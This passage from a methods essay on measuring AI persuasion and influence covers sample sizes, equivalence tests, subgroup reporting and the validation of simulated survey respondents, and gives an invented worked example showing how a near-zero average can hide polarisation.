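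Its advice on sample size is less suited to influence studies. It recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no benchmark exists, and requiring p < 0.005 for new claims. At that threshold, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 requires about 590 people. Political messages typically have an effect of about 0.1, which would require about 5,300. The paper also says that testing an interaction requires about four times the sample needed for an average effect, but the multiple is 16 if the interaction is half as large as the average effect, as in the earlier example.

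Preference evaluations need similar decisions, and the following steps are also inferences. The evaluator should specify whether the average is over votes or voters, and should show some people the same pair of answers twice. If model A wins 60% of votes and 20% of the people who see a pair twice change their vote, the earlier formula gives a persistent disagreement between people of 0.56, which is 58% of the votes' total variance of 0.96.

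### What to report

Even basic uncertainty is often missing from AI evaluations. In a review of fairness evaluations of hiring systems, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, makes such a measure a minimum requirement. An influence evaluation needs more than that:

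| What to report | Why | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect with an interval, plus both percentages for a yes-or-no outcome | An odds ratio alone gives no idea of how many people changed | CONSORT-SPI and *Principles and Guidelines* |
| Spread of changes in each condition | A wider spread with the AI suggests that effects vary | Partly *Principles and Guidelines* |
| Average absolute change in each condition | Rises and falls don't cancel | Inference |
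| Share moving a set distance each way, in each condition | A few people may move a long way | Inference |
| Lowest and highest share harmed | Subgroup averages can still hide harm | Inference |
| Effect in each named subgroup, and the difference between subgroups, with intervals | Separate significance tests can't show that groups differ | CONSORT-SPI and *Principles and Guidelines* |
| Result for the worst-affected subgroup | The largest groups dominate an average | Kutzner and colleagues, for simulations |

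*Principles and Guidelines* goes too far in asking researchers to report the range of individual effects, which they cannot observe in most experiments. Researchers can instead estimate the spread of effects under stated assumptions, or calculate limits on the share of people harmed, and should say which they have done.

In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the preferred analysis for traits such as age is a regression that shows how the effect changes along the whole scale, because researchers then don't have to choose a cut-off. The document also recommends that they describe any correction for multiple tests, or say that they made none.

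### Testing claims of no difference

A non-significant average effect, like a non-significant interaction, may only mean that the study was too small. Some researchers then use their results to calculate how likely the study was to detect an effect. The CONSORT explanation warns that this calculation has no value and can mislead readers.

An *equivalence test* is a better way to support a claim of no meaningful difference. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the effect is at or above the margin, and that it is at or below minus the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if

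(margin − estimate) / standard error > 1.645 and (margin + estimate) / standard error > 1.645

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. If only harm matters, one of the two tests is enough.

The choice of margin can decide the result. The stealth chatbot that argued about basic income had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations, and its published interval implies a 90% interval of about 0.005 to 0.063. An evaluator could reasonably claim "little effect" with a margin of 0.10, but not with a margin of 0.05, because the interval extends above it. Evaluators therefore have to set the margin before they see the data, and base it on the decision the evaluation will inform, since a shift of 0.05 might be trivial for one user and still matter in a close referendum.

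Equivalence tests need large samples. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero, a simple two-group comparison needs about 3,400 people with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations and 13,700 with a margin of 0.05. The three-week Replika trial ended with 155 people. Without adjustment for earlier scores, even an estimate of exactly zero would have ruled out only effects larger than about 0.26 standard deviations.

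*Principles and Guidelines* suggests that researchers "consider" equivalence tests. The firmer rule that nobody should claim "no effect" without one is an inference. The test also has to match the level of the claim. Population B, whose opposite effects cancel out, would easily pass an equivalence test on the average. For an evaluator to claim that no named subgroup moved, the results have to pass the test in every subgroup. This doesn't require a correction for multiple tests, because the evaluator can't make the claim if even one subgroup fails.

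### Testing claims of agreement

Claims that simulated participants match people should be tested against a simple baseline as well as human data. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends checking simulated answers against real ones, but a high score means little if predicting the average human answer every time would have scored just as well. Chen and colleagues drew up a validation procedure after testing synthetic users. It requires separate results for individuals and for the whole population, with the individual results compared with those from a lookup table or regression. It also requires reporting the share of unusable answers. On one version of the World Values Survey test, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy was 27% among its usable answers, but 16% if every unusable answer counted as wrong.

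Kutzner and colleagues recommend setting upper and lower limits for acceptable results before looking at the results. A simulated person fails if its answers are erratic or if they are more consistent than those of real people. Four of the seven authors founded or work for a company that sells such simulations, and the company paid for the other three's time, though their checklist requires validators to disclose such ties.

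Researchers should also choose prompts on one set of people and test them on another. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) gives an example in which the simulation that best reproduced a correlation in one half of a human sample produced a correlation of −0.02 for the other half, where the human data showed 0.36. Small samples may explain part of that gap, but a researcher who had reported only the first half would have presented the simulation as accurate.

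### A worked report

Suppose a company tests whether its assistant influences political views. It recruits 4,000 adults and asks each to rate their support for one of 40 policies from 0 to 100. A random half then discuss the policy with the assistant, the others chat with it about something unrelated, and everyone rates the policy again. Average support rises by only 0.3 points more among those who discussed the policy than among the others (p = 0.5), so the company reports the result under the headline "Our assistant does not change users' political views".

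Half the participants had leaned in favour of their policy and half against. The company had also set an average effect of 2 points as the smallest that would matter. It had defined harm as giving an extreme rating, below 10 or above 90, that the person would not otherwise have given, and had decided that harming 3% of people would be serious. Here is the full report, with invented numbers:

| Measure | Unrelated chat | Policy chat | Difference (95% interval) |
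|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in support | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 (−0.6 to 1.2) |
| Change among people leaning in favour | −2.0 | +2.0 | +4.0 (2.7 to 5.3) |
| Change among people leaning against | +2.0 | −1.4 | −3.4 (−4.7 to −2.1) |
| Average change towards first leaning | −2.0 | +1.7 | +3.7 (2.8 to 4.6) |
| Average absolute change | 9.7 | 10.5 | +0.8 (0.3 to 1.2) |
| Moved at least 10 points towards first leaning | 16% | 26% | +10 (8 to 13) |
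| Moved at least 10 points away from it | 25% | 18% | −7 (−9 to −4) |
| Extreme rating at the end | 12% | 19% | +7 (5 to 9) |

The 90% interval for the average effect runs from −0.5 to 1.1, inside the margin of 2 points, so the company can strengthen one part of its headline and claim that the assistant did not meaningfully change average support. That result would be enough for a campaign that wanted to know whether the assistant would swing a vote.

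The claim about users' views is wrong, however. The assistant moved both camps further in the direction they already leaned. Measuring this required a control group, because without the assistant both camps drifted 2 points back towards the middle. Comparing ratings before and after the policy chat would have given a shift of 1.7 points instead of 3.7.

The assistant also exceeded the company's limit on harm. By the bounds described earlier, it led between 7% and 19% of people to give an extreme rating they would not otherwise have given, and the lower bound is still about 5% after allowing for sampling error. The average absolute change is much less informative. It rose by only 0.8 points, because most of it comes from ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

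The assistant's effects on individuals remain uncertain. Within each camp, changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 12 points without the policy chat and 13 with it. If the assistant did not make answers more erratic, its effects on people in the same camp have a standard deviation of √(13² − 12²), or 5 points. If those effects also follow a bell curve, the assistant would have moved between a fifth and a quarter of people against their first leaning. The company therefore can't claim that the assistant entrenches everyone.

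The company had also named people under 25 as a subgroup, but only 400 took part. The assistant moved them 5.0 points towards their first leaning, compared with 3.6 for everyone else. The difference of 1.4 points has a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.0. Because this interval includes zero and extends past the 2-point margin for equivalence, the company can't conclude that young people are more easily influenced or that they are equally influenced.

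### Cost, privacy and selective reporting

Most of this report would cost the company almost nothing, because it uses the same people and the same two ratings as the headline result. Precise subgroup estimates would be expensive, because detecting an interaction of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power at p < 0.005 takes about 85,000 people. Few evaluators can afford that, and a standard that required it would probably be ignored. A wide interval for a subgroup effect is therefore acceptable if it is reported honestly.

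Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that checklists burden evaluators and duplicate work, and that few people have adopted them. Their system fills in what it can from existing records and accepts incomplete entries. When they applied it to 635 benchmarks, the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the system looked for. A short checklist that evaluators complete may therefore be more useful than a long one they leave mostly blank.

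CONSORT asks researchers to say how others can access anonymised individual data, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends depositing it in a public repository. But someone's age, town and view on abortion may be enough to identify them. CONSORT-SPI lets researchers give legal or ethical reasons for not sharing. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a table for each condition showing how many people moved from each range of starting ratings to each range of final ratings. Readers could then calculate most of the figures in the worked report. Hiding cells with very few people protects those people's privacy, but it may also hide the small groups at greatest risk, so independent auditors should have access to the full data.

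Requiring subgroup results could also encourage evaluators to publish only the convenient ones. Medicine has this problem despite its rules. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* reviewed 30 trials, eight of which had protocols available. Six of those eight reported fewer subgroup analyses than planned, and the other two presented unplanned analyses as planned. Registering the list of subgroups publicly lets readers spot such changes, but only if they compare the list with the published results. Evaluators should report every subgroup on the list, including those with too few people to analyse, and label any others as exploratory.

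Some decisions need only an average. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models simulate Europeans' answers to a survey about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest errors about individuals, but other models sometimes came closer to the real spread of answers. Several models largely preserved the order of age and education groups despite their errors about individuals. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues recommend testing whichever property the user needs, and they do not combine the results into one score. By the same reasoning, an evaluator forecasting a vote can skip the limits on individual harm, as long as the conclusion is only about the vote.

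### A reduced version for small studies

*Principles and Guidelines* argues against a lighter version of its own rules because they depend on one another. Planning a subgroup analysis, for example, achieves little if the study has too few participants. That is a good reason for small studies to make narrower claims, but not to ignore the standard. Kutzner and colleagues are more practical and treat three of their twelve items as the minimum: the intended use, the level of the claim, and results for each subgroup named in advance.

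For an influence study with about 200 people, a workable minimum would be:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with its population, comparison, direction and level.
2. Record starting views, and include a control group.
3. Report the average effect and the effect in each starting camp, with intervals, and plot everyone's change.
4. State the largest effect in each direction that the intervals allow, and do not claim "no effect" without an equivalence test.
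5. Leave other subgroups to larger studies, but describe any serious harm to a participant.

With 200 people split evenly between conditions and camps, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.28 standard deviations for the average effect and ±0.39 for each camp. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating narrows these margins to about ±0.17 and ±0.24. A study of this size could detect strong polarisation but would usually miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

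Studies of AI answers can be even smaller. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, for fewer than 100 items because they are often inaccurate at that size. With fewer than 15 items, the minimum evalstats requires, evaluators can simply show every result.
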